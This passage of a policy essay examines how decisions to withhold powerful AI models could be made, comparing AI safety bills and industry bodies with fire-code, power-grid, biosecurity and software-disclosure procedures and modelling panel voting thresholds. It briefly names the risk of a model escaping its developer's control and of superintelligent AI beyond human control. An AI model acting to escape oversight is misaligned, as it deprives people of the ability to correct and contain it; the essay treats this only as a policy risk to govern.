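Anthropic later turned its framework into a draft bill and shared it with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would limit the power to withhold a model to foreseeable, near-term risks from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The risk would have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

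The bill would give a developer a hearing before someone who had not already made the decision, which Anthropic did not have in June. It would also have made the Fable 5 order much harder to obtain, which benefits the company that drafted the bill. A judge might find the high threshold difficult to apply, because the government would have to predict damage on that scale from a model that had not yet caused any. The threshold protects developers well against a hasty order, but it could leave a dangerous model on sale while the government collected evidence.

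Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November with five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess risks before they train a model or use it internally, not only before they sell it. Government agencies or authorised outsiders would test models and could block those with unacceptable risks. Evaluators embedded in a company would check its safeguards. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor, so that people remain involved if AI begins to improve itself. Finally, regulators could stop the training or release of a model above a certain level of capability if its safeguards were not equally strong. Anthropic has adopted an experimental version of the waiting period, but it lasts only 14 days.

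A few hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published an essay that went further in one respect. They called for limits on how capable a superintelligent AI should become compared with people, even if it does what its developers intend, because people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. UA.News described the limits as flexible. Such a limit would be hard for a committee to apply. Amodei's regulators could at least compare a model's test results with its safeguards, but OpenAI's proposal requires a measure of how far a model exceeds human ability in general, and people would disagree about that measure before they considered any particular model.

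Other critics thought Amodei had asked for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, responded by promoting his and Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objected to the idea that Anthropic can improve the industry by example while competing to lead it. In his view, the competition also pushes rivals to build superintelligence faster, and Anthropic's safety practices are too weak to make up for that. Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

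In November a panel of experts convened by California Governor Gavin Newsom recommended another public alternative, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state, not the companies, would set baseline standards, and officials could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. The state would also license auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence. The panel suggested that officials might assign auditors to companies, which would be a more direct remedy than any SAFA certificate for the pressure that Saurous described. These are only recommendations, and Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws on the same subjects.

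| Proposal | Who could stop a release | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's plan | Not the outside evaluator | None |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body itself | Only after the voluntary stage ends |
| SAFA | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Amodei's November principles | Government agencies or authorised outsiders | Unacceptable risk, or safeguards too weak for the model's capability |
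| California panel | State officials | An emergency that the company will not contain |

### SAFA's procedures so far

Reports about SAFA have mostly covered its tasks and possible leaders, so it is too early to say that it would break any of ANSI's requirements for standards bodies. Its founders could still adopt suitable rules before it opens.

| Requirement | What is known about SAFA | What is unknown |
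|---|---|---|
| Notice | OpenAI confirmed the project on 15 September; most other details came from unnamed sources | Whether SAFA will publish draft standards, accept comments or announce a review of a particular model |
| Balance | Three competing AI developers are planning it; Meta and many open-source developers are likely to be outside the first round | Who may join, how many votes the founders will have, and whether users or the public will have any |
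| Consensus | The founders want common standards | Who votes, what majority they need, and whether SAFA would vote on individual models at all |
| Objections | Nothing | Whether SAFA must answer objections in writing, and how it would handle those that contain dangerous information |
| Appeals | No federal agency would oversee SAFA as the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA | Whether a developer or an outsider could appeal, who would hear the case, and whether a model would stay off the market in the meantime |

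## Procedures for urgent or secret matters in other fields

The ordinary ANSI process takes months and records almost everything in writing, which works for product standards such as those for saws and helmets. Some organisations have had to decide faster, or on evidence they could not publish, and have still kept part of the process. They differ in which parts they dropped and what they used instead.

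| Arrangement | Requirement relaxed | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| ANSI provisional standards | Time to respond; appeal before adoption | A two-year limit and a duty to start the full process |
| Fire code amendments between editions | The full revision cycle | A high vote on merit and another on urgency |
| Confidential standards for the power grid | Open drafting and comment; reasons for the voters | Drafters with security clearance, secrecy agreements and government approval |
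| US review of two bird flu papers | Public access to the evidence | Advice from an expert board, which later reconsidered it |
| Coordinated disclosure of software flaws | Prompt notice to users | A date on which the finder publishes |
| Cryptography review group of 2026 | Open review before the announcement; written procedures | Named experts, then publication of the papers |

### ANSI's provisional standards

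When a matter cannot wait for the ordinary schedule, ANSI's procedure for provisional standards still requires a vote but allows as little as two weeks for it. That is less than half the shortest public review of an ordinary draft, so many of the people affected will probably not hear of a provisional standard until it is in place.

In exchange, they get an end date within two years and a full process that starts soon after approval. Supporters of the provisional text therefore have to win approval again, against opponents who have had time to prepare and can point to how the rule worked in practice.

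A small manufacturer whose product doesn't meet a provisional standard could lose its customers well before the two-year end date, and winning its objection later would not bring them back. An objector can ask ANSI to withdraw the standard for cause, but the written exchange alone can take 60 days.

Even with a time limit, a single ballot on an urgent text also has a weakness, because members who like the text have little reason to ask whether it could have waited.

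### Separate votes on merit and urgency

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) can change a code between editions with a "tentative interim amendment". In a ballot letter about one proposed amendment, NFPA (2023) asked committee members to vote on the proposal's technical merits and on whether the matter was "of an emergency nature". Under the rule NFPA described in 2013, the committee could recommend approval only if three-fourths of its voting members agreed on each point.

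If all 24 members of a committee vote, the amendment needs 18 votes on merit and 18 on urgency. If 22 members think the change is right but only 17 think it is urgent, the proposal fails and has to wait for the next edition. A simple majority therefore can't use the fast route unless it persuades enough other members that the delay would matter.

The NFPA also keeps public comment. The 2023 proposal was due to appear in the May/June issue of its newsletter. Comments were open until 12 July and were to go to the committee. In April 2026, HFM Magazine's *NFPA weekly update* listed a proposal on outdoor hydrogen tanks that was open for comment until 4 May. After the comment period, the NFPA's Standards Council decides whether to issue the amendment. This process takes months, compared with years for an ordinary revision. An amendment lasts only until the next edition, when the committee must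 reconsider it through the full process.

The NFPA defines "emergency" broadly, which makes its vote on urgency less strict. Under its regulations, an emergency can be a previously unknown hazard, but also an error that the committee overlooked in the last revision or a conflict between two codes. In March 2026, according to HFM Magazine, a committee passed an amendment to storage rules in the 2027 edition of the flammable liquids code. Correcting a new edition before builders rely on it may be sensible, but few people outside the NFPA would call that an emergency. The high voting threshold probably restrains committees more than the definition does.

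### Secret standards for the power grid

The NFPA publishes the text it votes on and the reasons for it. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes rules for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada, has a process for cases in which it cannot publish them. If an intelligence agency learned that attackers could take over a common type of relay, a public draft about that relay would alert other attackers to the weakness. Power companies must follow NERC's rules once regulators approve them, so secrecy would hide the reasons for a legal duty.

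NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2023) lets its board of trustees start the process in a "national security emergency situation". The board would generally act on information from the US president, the Canadian prime minister or a security or intelligence agency in either country. NERC's staff then propose a drafting team from a list of experts they identified in advance, and the officers of its standards committee approve the team. Every drafter must have a security clearance and the right technical knowledge, and sign a strict confidentiality agreement. As far as practical, the team reviews its work with government officials as it goes.

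Only companies that would have to follow the standard may comment on the draft, and only if they have designated employees who have signed confidentiality agreements with NERC. But anyone on NERC's general register of voters can join the pool for the ballot, which takes place in the last ten days of the comment period. The drafters must consider and answer every comment, but they send the answers only to the people who received the draft.

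Voters see the proposed rule but not its justification, which only the cleared drafters may read. The manual also forbids staff to give voters confidential background. Voters can therefore judge whether the rule is workable, but the drafters and officials decide whether it is needed. A power company, for example, could object that disconnecting the relay would cause blackouts or cost too much, but it could hardly argue that the threat was exaggerated, because it would not know what the threat was.

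The manual has separate procedures for imminent and non-imminent threats. If a threat is not imminent, NERC adds a quality review, asks its standards committee to approve the draft for comment, and holds another ballot if the draft changes significantly. The board can also order an immediate alert to the industry and have the standard written afterwards, so NERC doesn't have to rush the permanent rule to get a warning out.

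If the ballot succeeds, NERC's board must adopt the standard and file it with the government authorities for approval. In the United States, that authority is the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which can approve a standard or send it back but cannot rewrite it. This review matters more for confidential standards because the commission, unlike most of the voters, can be told why the rule exists. But a government agency will probably have prompted the standard, and the manual sets no additional test for confidential ones.

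The arrangements for secrecy also look unfinished. The manual requires confidentiality agreements from drafters and commenters, but not clearly from every voter who receives the draft. Its appeals procedure makes no exception for confidential standards and gives no instructions for complaints that depend on secret facts. NERC would have to publish the complaint and other relevant materials, give 30 days' notice of the hearing, and let other affected companies speak.

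Perhaps nobody has needed any, because NERC does not seem to have announced a standard made this way. It had an obvious occasion to make one after gunmen shot out transformers at the Metcalf substation in California in April 2013. In March 2014, the commission gave NERC 90 days to write a physical security standard. NERC shortened its ordinary comment and voting periods, worked in public, and filed the standard in May. The standard requires grid owners to identify their most critical substations and plan for attacks on them, but lets them keep the lists and plans on their own premises. Only the facts about particular sites were dangerous to reveal, so the rule itself could be public and voters could read the reasons for it.

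NERC is now replacing the manual. Its board approved an overhaul in February 2026 (Mitchell, *NERC Standard Modernization Effort Moves to Implementation Phase*). Texas RE (2026), which oversees grid reliability in most of Texas, listed the ballot on the revised rules for 16–26 October. An August plan from NAESB (2026), an energy industry standards body, treats 2026 and 2027 as transition years between the old process and the new one. The confidential procedure may therefore change before anyone uses it.

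### The bird flu papers

NERC's voters can read the rule they vote on, but a US advisory board that reviewed two papers on bird flu in 2011 wanted to keep the papers' text from the public.

Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered the H5N1 virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The US government, which had helped fund both projects, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, whether the papers were safe to publish.

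The board unanimously recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government announced this advice in December 2011. Neither the board nor the government could order the journals to comply, but both journals held the papers back while the argument continued.

The plan to redact the papers depended on giving the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them, for example to recognise dangerous mutations in wild birds. Nobody had a system for deciding who qualified, and officials ran into legal and practical obstacles when they tried to design one. Without such a system, redaction meant withholding the details from nearly everyone. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva concluded that both papers should eventually appear in full.

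The board met again in private on 29–30 March. It had revised manuscripts and a classified briefing, and both researchers presented their work in person. Fouchier's revision made it clearer that ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it. The board now voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's data and methods after some further revision. The second vote was exactly two-thirds in favour, so the recommendation would have failed under ANSI's example voting rule if one supporter had voted against it. Kawaoka's paper came out in May and Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government granted him an export licence.

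Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained in a letter to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers for the March meeting to produce the result they wanted. He also objected that the experts who advised the board were doing similar research and had an interest in continuing it. The NIH denied that it had steered the outcome. Under ANSI's rules, a complaint like this would probably have counted as a claim of dominance, and someone would have had to investigate it. The board's process had no equivalent step, and outsiders could not judge the complaint because they had not been at the meeting.

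Other countries also had reason to complain. The virus that Fouchier altered came from Indonesia, where people were still dying of H5N1, yet an American panel had advised on whether Indonesian laboratories could read the results. The Geneva meeting let foreign scientists give their views, though many of those present worked on influenza and were likely to favour publication.

The reversal does not show that the first recommendation was a mistake. The recommendation delayed publication by a few months, during which the researchers clarified their results and the board learned more, and the delay did little harm to the papers. But the board changed its advice partly because restricted access had proved unworkable, which is a poor reason to think that full publication was safe. Anyone who proposes to release something only to selected users needs to know beforehand who will select them and how.

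### Deadlines for publishing software flaws

The biosecurity board set no date by which it had to reconsider, whereas people who find software flaws usually set a deadline. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker privately so that the maker can prepare a fix before attackers learn of the flaw. Users get no warning during this time, though they are at risk. If the maker could decide how long to keep the flaw secret, it might never fix it, since repairs cost money and an unknown flaw does little harm to sales.

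A fixed deadline means that the maker of a piece of software doesn't decide when its flaws are made public. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled reports of such flaws for decades, adopted a standard period of 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, adopted 90 days. If the maker produces a fix in time, Project Zero's 2021 policy gives users another 30 days to install it before the team publishes the details. The maker gets only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw, because secrecy then protects users much less.

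Under a fixed deadline, nobody has to agree on when to publish, so a maker gains nothing by stalling. The drawback is that the date stays the same whatever the circumstances. In January 2015 Google published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft planned to release the fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft complained that the decision felt less like principle than a "gotcha", and that customers might suffer. Google could reply that every maker would like more time, and that a negotiable deadline would soon have no force. The next month it nevertheless added a grace period of up to 14 days for makers that had scheduled a fix. A limited extension seems a fair compromise, since the maker still can't postpone publication indefinitely.

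In 2025 Project Zero also began a trial in which it announces, within a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline expires. It keeps the technical details secret. This restores some of the notice that users lose under coordinated disclosure, and lets outsiders see whether a maker is slow to fix the flaw. The announcement might encourage attackers to examine the product, although they learn very little about a flaw in a large program from the program's name alone.

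### The cryptography review group

These deadlines assume that the maker can fix the flaw in weeks or months. Encryption takes far longer to replace. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that US agencies have until the end of 2030 to switch their most important systems to key-exchange methods designed to resist quantum computers, and until 2035 for the remaining systems. If someone found a practical attack on encryption already in use, publishing it after 90 days would leave most users exposed.

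In the summer of 2026 Anthropic avoided this problem because the flaw it disclosed was in a method not yet in use. Its Mythos Preview model had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method that NIST was reviewing. *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS*, a newsletter by qtonicquantum, says that Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and coordinated the announcement with them. The designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the attack became public. They could act that quickly because they had already had weeks to check the mathematics and nobody had to replace a working system.

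The next case concerned ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two finished NIST standards for resisting quantum computers. Both rely on hard problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Unreleased Claude models had found a quantum method that solves some of these problems faster than earlier methods, but only at sizes far larger than anyone uses. Anthropic privately showed these results to several cryptographers on 16 November, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. It also shared drafts with the US government, and published four papers on 30 November. In its statement, which Mediafax's *AI-ul Anthropic a descoperit o metodă de atac asupra criptării viitorului* reproduces, the company said it had tried and failed to extend the method into a practical threat.

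The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) reports that 21 cryptographers launched the Cryptography Incident Review Group online the weekend before the article was published. It describes the group's purpose as advising on how to disclose a newly found weakness, tell the people affected, and prepare for the next one. Members serve in a personal capacity.

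The group published its assessment on the same day as the papers. It concluded that the attack "falls far short of compromising the current NIST standards" and that organisations should keep adopting them, because delay would prolong their reliance on older encryption that a quantum computer could break more easily. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* quotes the assessment at length. The group expected other researchers to improve the attack. However, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), it estimated that breaking today's encryption this way would take a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long.

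This procedure had very little in common with ANSI's. The Free Press Journal's *'Not An Anthropic Group'*, citing CyberScoop, noted that the group's website did not explain how it would select incidents or publish findings, or whether it had any formal authority. Outsiders could not comment on who should belong or appeal the assessment. Anthropic kept all the important decisions. It chose the first reviewers, set the date, and decided which results to publish, selecting what it called "the most impactful full papers".

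The group's independence is hard to assess. Several of its members had seen the findings before the announcement, and some have commercial ties. Chris Peikert, for example, is chief scientific officer of the cryptocurrency company Algorand. The membership list in IT之家's *松口气* (2026) also includes Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, who helped design both of the standards under review. His design work gives him an interest in a favourable verdict, but it also makes him one of the people best able to judge the attack. Excluding everyone with a stake in lattices would have removed much of the expertise the group needed.

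Publishing the papers was the best safeguard, because any cryptographer could then check the group's assessment for mistakes. But Anthropic could publish them only because the attack was harmless. If it had been practical, the public would have had to trust the judgement of 21 people with no written procedures when that judgement mattered most. Peikert had argued on 20 November that AI developers should give academic cryptographers access to their best models and report failed attacks as well as successful ones. This would let outside researchers assess a risk for themselves before there was anything to announce.

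Secrecy was also hard to keep for even two weeks. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) describes how word spread among researchers after a mid-November workshop on lattices at MIT. On 29 November an Anthropic engineer posted a link to the group's website, and by midday the post had more than 1.9 million views. He then wrote that the group was independent and that his post was not an announcement. Some experts told CNN that the lack of information caused undue panic, including in boardrooms. Hours before the papers appeared, two members of Congress asked for a classified briefing.

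Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, wishes everyone had waited patiently for the disclosure, but the public had no official notice that one was coming or when. Reassurance from individuals did not stop the rumours. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had already written on 27 November that a major theoretical result was coming and would not endanger systems in use. A short notice like Project Zero's, giving a publication date and the group's preliminary view of the danger, might have worked better because people who had read the drafts would have signed it.

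## Voting rules when one kind of error cannot be undone

Every consensus rule has a default, which is what happens if the group fails to agree. If a committee cannot agree on a new guard for woodworking saws, it issues no standard and manufacturers keep selling their existing saws. Members who prefer those saws therefore need only enough votes to keep the other side from reaching the threshold.

### What a deadlock does to an unreleased model

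The status quo for an AI model that is finished but not on sale could be that customers cannot use it, or that its developer may sell it without anyone's permission. A failed vote might therefore keep the model in the laboratory or leave the developer free to sell it. If a joint body needs consensus to withhold the model, a deadlock favours the developer and its customers. If it needs consensus to release the model, a deadlock favours the people at risk and any rival that wants the model delayed.

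Demis Hassabis's plan for a standards body would make review voluntary at first and compulsory later, which would change the default after an inconclusive review. The developer could still release the model during the voluntary stage, but once review was compulsory, the model would stay off the US market, even if the testers and the evidence were the same.

Other institutions have reversed a default on purpose. Under the trade system that preceded the World Trade Organization, a dispute ruling took effect only by consensus, so a single objection could block it. The WTO now adopts rulings automatically unless its members reject them by consensus. A country that wants to block a ruling must persuade every other member, including the one that won the case.

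A default can also settle a tied vote. In 2021 the four members of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) split 2–2 on a proposed electricity trading service for the Southeast. Under the Federal Power Act, a deadlock on such a filing counts as acceptance, so opponents needed a majority to stop it (Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, *FERC Deadlocked, SEEM Moves Forward*, 2021). The "Deadlock Order", as Judge Wilkins called it in a later court case, took effect by operation of law (opinions by Judges Wilkins and Rao, 2023). There was still disagreement over what the tie had approved. In a statement on the FERC website, a commissioner who had voted in favour complained that the official notice covered only some of the twelve related filings, although all of them had taken effect. A default for AI models would need to specify what it covers, because "release" can mean access for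 a few hospitals, sale to the public, or publication of the model itself.

A deadline would make the default matter more often. *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2024) models two factions that must both support a project for it to proceed, and that can wait to learn which of them it will benefit. They sometimes wait too long but never too little, so a deadline often leaves the group better off. In that model, however, the deadline pushes the committee towards approval. A body reviewing AI models would have to decide whether its deadline should favour approval or refusal.

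### The unilateralist's curse

Without a joint body, any developer with a dangerous capability can release it alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why this produces too many releases even if every developer means well. Each party estimates the value of an action, some estimates are too high, and the party with the highest estimate acts. The paper's historical example is Thomas Austin, one of many people who could have introduced European rabbits to Australia. He expected little harm and released a few in 1859.

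If each of *N* parties has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful action to be worthwhile, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each party independently errs 5% of the time, the chance that at least one errs is 40% with ten parties and 64% with twenty. The model assumes that no party is greedy or careless and that their estimates are unbiased. But AI developers gain sales from a release, which probably makes their error rate, *p*, larger.

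The same formula applies in reverse when an action requires every party's agreement, because any one of them can block a good action by being too pessimistic. Bostrom and colleagues cite the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. Giving every AI developer a veto over releases would therefore replace the unilateralist's curse with this opposite problem.

Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies for the unilateralist's curse. The parties can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, although sharing may be slow or may itself spread the dangerous information. A party can also correct its own estimate by assuming that it is the most optimistic member of the group and asking whether the action would still be worthwhile. In their example, where estimates have a standard deviation of one, the best policy is to act only if the estimated value is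 above 0.54 with two parties, or above 1 with four. This correction needs no communication, but Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do the reasoning. A forum post, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, rejects the idea that the curse affects all agents as such.

The remaining remedy is for each party to defer to the group when acting, even if it privately disagrees. The parties could follow existing laws, let one member decide, or hold a majority vote. A majority vote in effect follows the median estimate instead of the highest one, and in the paper's simulation with five parties it came close to the result that perfect knowledge would give. Deference has worked in practice, at least temporarily. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety, and the pause held until the Asilomar conference produced guidelines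 in February 1975.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest a vote among those able to take the action, but they see problems with it. A company that stopped building powerful models because it thought them dangerous would lose its vote, which would skew the electorate towards optimists. People whom the action affects might also deserve a vote. A party that intends to go ahead whatever the result has a weak claim to a vote, because it would give up no freedom while the others would. This is a good reason for a joint body of AI developers to let a developer vote only if it promises to abide by the result, though such promises carry the same antitrust risk that makes joint withholding hard.

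### A nine-member panel

Suppose nine people review each model and vote on whether it is safe to release. Each one is wrong one time in five, whether the model is dangerous or safe, and their errors are independent. Under a simple majority, a dangerous model gets out if at least five members err. The probability of this is the sum, for *i* from 5 to 9, of

C(9, *i*) × 0.2^*i* × 0.8^(9 − *i*)

where C(9, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* members out of nine. The sum is 2.0%, a tenth of one member's error rate. A safe model is equally unlikely to fail. Other thresholds trade one error against the other.

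| Rule | Releases a dangerous model | Blocks a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Any one member can release | 86.6% | Below 0.0001% |
| Withholding needs six votes | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| Simple majority | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Release needs six votes | 0.3% | 8.6% |
| Release needs seven votes | 0.03% | 26.2% |
| Release needs all nine votes | Below 0.0001% | 86.6% |

The first and last rows show the two forms of the unilateralist's curse. The two rows that require six votes use a two-thirds threshold, as in ANSI's example of a voting rule, and differ only in the default. In about 8% of reviews the panel splits five to four, so neither side has six votes and the default applies. Defaulting to release makes the panel 28 times as likely to release a dangerous model, and defaulting to withholding makes it 28 times as likely to withhold a safe one.

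### How much worse one error has to be

A stricter rule makes sense if a wrong release does more harm than a wrong refusal. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, combine the relevant quantities in a ratio, κ:

κ = (chance that the model is dangerous × cost of releasing it) ÷ (chance that it is safe × cost of blocking it)

The best threshold minimises the chance of blocking a safe model plus κ times the chance of releasing a dangerous one. On the nine-member panel, raising the threshold from five votes to six changes the result only when exactly five members favour release. That happens for 6.6% of safe models and 1.65% of dangerous ones. If the two types are equally common, the change blocks four safe models for each dangerous one it stops, so it is worthwhile only if κ is above 4.

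By the same method, a seventh vote is worth requiring only if κ is above 64, an eighth above 1,024, and unanimity above 16,384. If κ is below one-quarter, withholding should need six votes instead.

If one model in ten is dangerous, a wrong release must be more than 36 times as bad as a wrong refusal to justify the six-vote rule, and more than 576 times as bad to justify the seven-vote rule. A model that could help someone shut down a country's power grid might meet both thresholds, but one that writes slightly more convincing scam emails might meet neither, particularly if banks could use it to detect scams.

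The method is less helpful when the harm from one kind of error has no obvious limit. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers a proposed treaty to halt work towards superintelligent AI. It lists human extinction as the consequence of wrongly refusing to sign. The consequences of wrongly halting include losing economic, scientific and medical benefits and falling behind countries that carry on. Anyone who takes extinction seriously can get a κ high enough to require unanimity, with which this panel would block 87% of safe models. The result then depends almost entirely on the probability of extinction, which may be what the members disagree about.

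The panel may also count caution twice. In the calculation, members judge only whether a model is dangerous, and the threshold accounts for how harmful each kind of error would be. If members also vote against release over a slight doubt because a mistake would be terrible, the panel will block many more safe models than the table suggests. The voting question should therefore be whether the model is dangerous, with the standard of proof stated in advance.

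### When members make the same mistake

The panel's low error rates depend mostly on its members judging independently. Suppose three of the nine members work for one company and always vote together, while the other six remain independent. The three are wrong together one time in five, the same rate as any single member. A simple majority now releases a dangerous model 7.0% of the time instead of 2.0%. Requiring six votes for release brings the figure back to 2.0%, but the panel then blocks a safe model 16% of the time. ANSI's balance rule allows one interest category to hold up to a third of the seats in safety work, so a panel with three such members can comply and still lose much of the benefit of having nine people.

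Shared evidence can do more damage than a shared employer. If all nine members rely on the same flawed test from the model's developer, they may all make the same mistake, and no voting threshold will correct it. The panel is then only as reliable as the test. This is a way for the developer to dominate the panel through expertise, even when members have no financial tie to it.

Li and Hai measured how often such errors coincide among AI systems. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four tasks with known answers, such as checking whether a computer program was correct. Models from different families often failed on the same cases. If each judge is wrong 20% of the time, the correlations they found between most pairs of models would keep a panel's error rate from falling below a floor of between 4% and 18% (21–90% of a single judge's error), however many judges it had. Asking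 the same model repeatedly barely helped.

These figures come from AI judges on short tasks, so they don't show how correlated human experts' errors would be. Experts with different training might make less correlated errors, though perhaps not if they had all read the same 30-page safety report. The figures apply more directly to a body that uses several AI models to grade its tests.

Li and Hai also found that modelling the correlations changed the best threshold in about 41% of cases, but most of the reduction in losses came from weighting the two kinds of error unequally. According to their theory, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of safety than it appears if members' errors coincide more often on dangerous models than on safe ones, because everyone may have missed the same thing. A body that wanted fewer errors would probably gain more by giving some members a separate test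 of the model than by raising the threshold from six votes to seven.

### Undoing a delay and undoing a release

A panel that wrongly withholds a model can release it next month. A wrong release is harder to correct, and how much harder depends on how the company releases the model. If the company runs the model on its own computers, it can cut off access, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 within a day of the government's order. That prevents further use but does not reverse an attack that has already happened. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which anyone with enough computing power can use to run the model), other people can keep copies, and nobody can reliably recall them. Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse is worse for irreversible acts, though it also exists for acts that people can undo with some difficulty.

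This difference supports a stricter threshold for publishing weights than for offering the same model as a service. It also supports withholding by default, provided someone reconsiders the decision. Under the six-vote rule, a safe model has an 8.6% chance of failing one review. If a new panel reviews it again, and its errors are independent of the first panel's, the chance that the model fails both times is 0.7%.

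However, repeated reviews also increase the chance that a dangerous model is approved. A model with a 0.3% chance of passing each review has a 2.1% chance of passing at least one of seven, slightly higher than under a single simple-majority vote, and a 3.0% chance of passing at least one of ten. This is the unilateralist's curse again, with successive panels in place of separate developers. A developer that could resubmit an unchanged model every month would eventually find a lenient panel. The calculation therefore supports allowing a second review when the model, its safeguards or the evidence has changed, but not unlimited attempts on the same file.

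### Developers outside the body

The panel's error rates cover only the models it controls. Suppose three developers outside the body have models with the same dangerous capability, and each wrongly judges release to be safe one time in five. The chance that at least one of them releases its model is 48.8%. Including the panel's own models raises this to 49.0% if the panel needs six votes and 49.8% if it needs a simple majority, so the choice of threshold changes the public's risk by less than one percentage point.

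SAFA, the private body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, would have this problem from the start. Hassabis's plan has it too. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* points out that he does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers take part. Some of these developers disagree with the aim as well as the method. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access to AI, not from technological barriers.

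Withholding a model can still be useful if outsiders are behind. If no one else can match the model for six months, holding it back gives software makers six months to fix the flaws it can find. The benefit shrinks as outsiders catch up, while members keep losing customers. A decision to withhold that was right in January could therefore bring mostly losses by July, even though the model is as dangerous as before.

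### The harm that withholding does

Even though a decision to delay can be reversed, the delay may cause permanent harm. A hospital that cannot use a model to find flaws in its software may be attacked in the meantime, and releasing the model later will not help the patients harmed. Delaying a model that speeds up medical research causes similar harm, which is harder to see because nobody can identify the patients who would have lived. These losses count as harm from blocking, so they lower κ. If the model mainly helps defenders and attackers already have something nearly as good, κ could fall below one-quarter, and the burden should then be on those who want to withhold the model.

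Giving the model to selected defenders reduces this harm, but most of the world's hospitals and small firms will not be among them. Countries can be left out too. According to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI delayed wide release of their latest models under pressure from the Trump administration. The delays seemed to surprise other countries that rely on American technology, and led to talks between the EU and the US government about access.

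Another objection to collective restraint, which Bostrom and colleagues concede, is that many advances came from dissidents whose contemporaries would have voted against them. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the officials with access to the documents. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against Bostrom and colleagues. They reply that people may remember dissidents' successes better than their failures, and that acting alone may have been useful in the past because it offset excessive deference to authority.

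Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that society can tolerate many overoptimistic individuals if someone else checks their work. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug, for example, should usually send it on for testing despite a warning of side effects, because later stages exist to catch bad drugs. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he named future AI as an example of all three. The record of successful dissidents is therefore weak evidence about acts whose worst outcome is unfamiliar and permanent, though it is better evidence about ordinary AI products, which most models under review may turn out to be.

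The hardest objection to answer is that the principle could help groups that are already powerful to coordinate. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier working paper, raises this objection to its own principle and gives the example of a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom can destroy it by leaving. Society may be better off if the bosses act on their own judgement and the cartel collapses.

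AI developers who withhold a model from customers can usually still use it themselves to write software, find security flaws or build the next model. A joint decision not to sell could therefore increase the members' advantage over everyone else, including governments that might want to regulate them. The nine-member calculation leaves this out because it assumes that a withheld model has no effects. If the developer keeps using the model internally, the panel is deciding who gets to use a dangerous model rather than whether anyone does, and the people it excludes have the strongest reason to want a vote.

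## A withholding procedure built from these requirements

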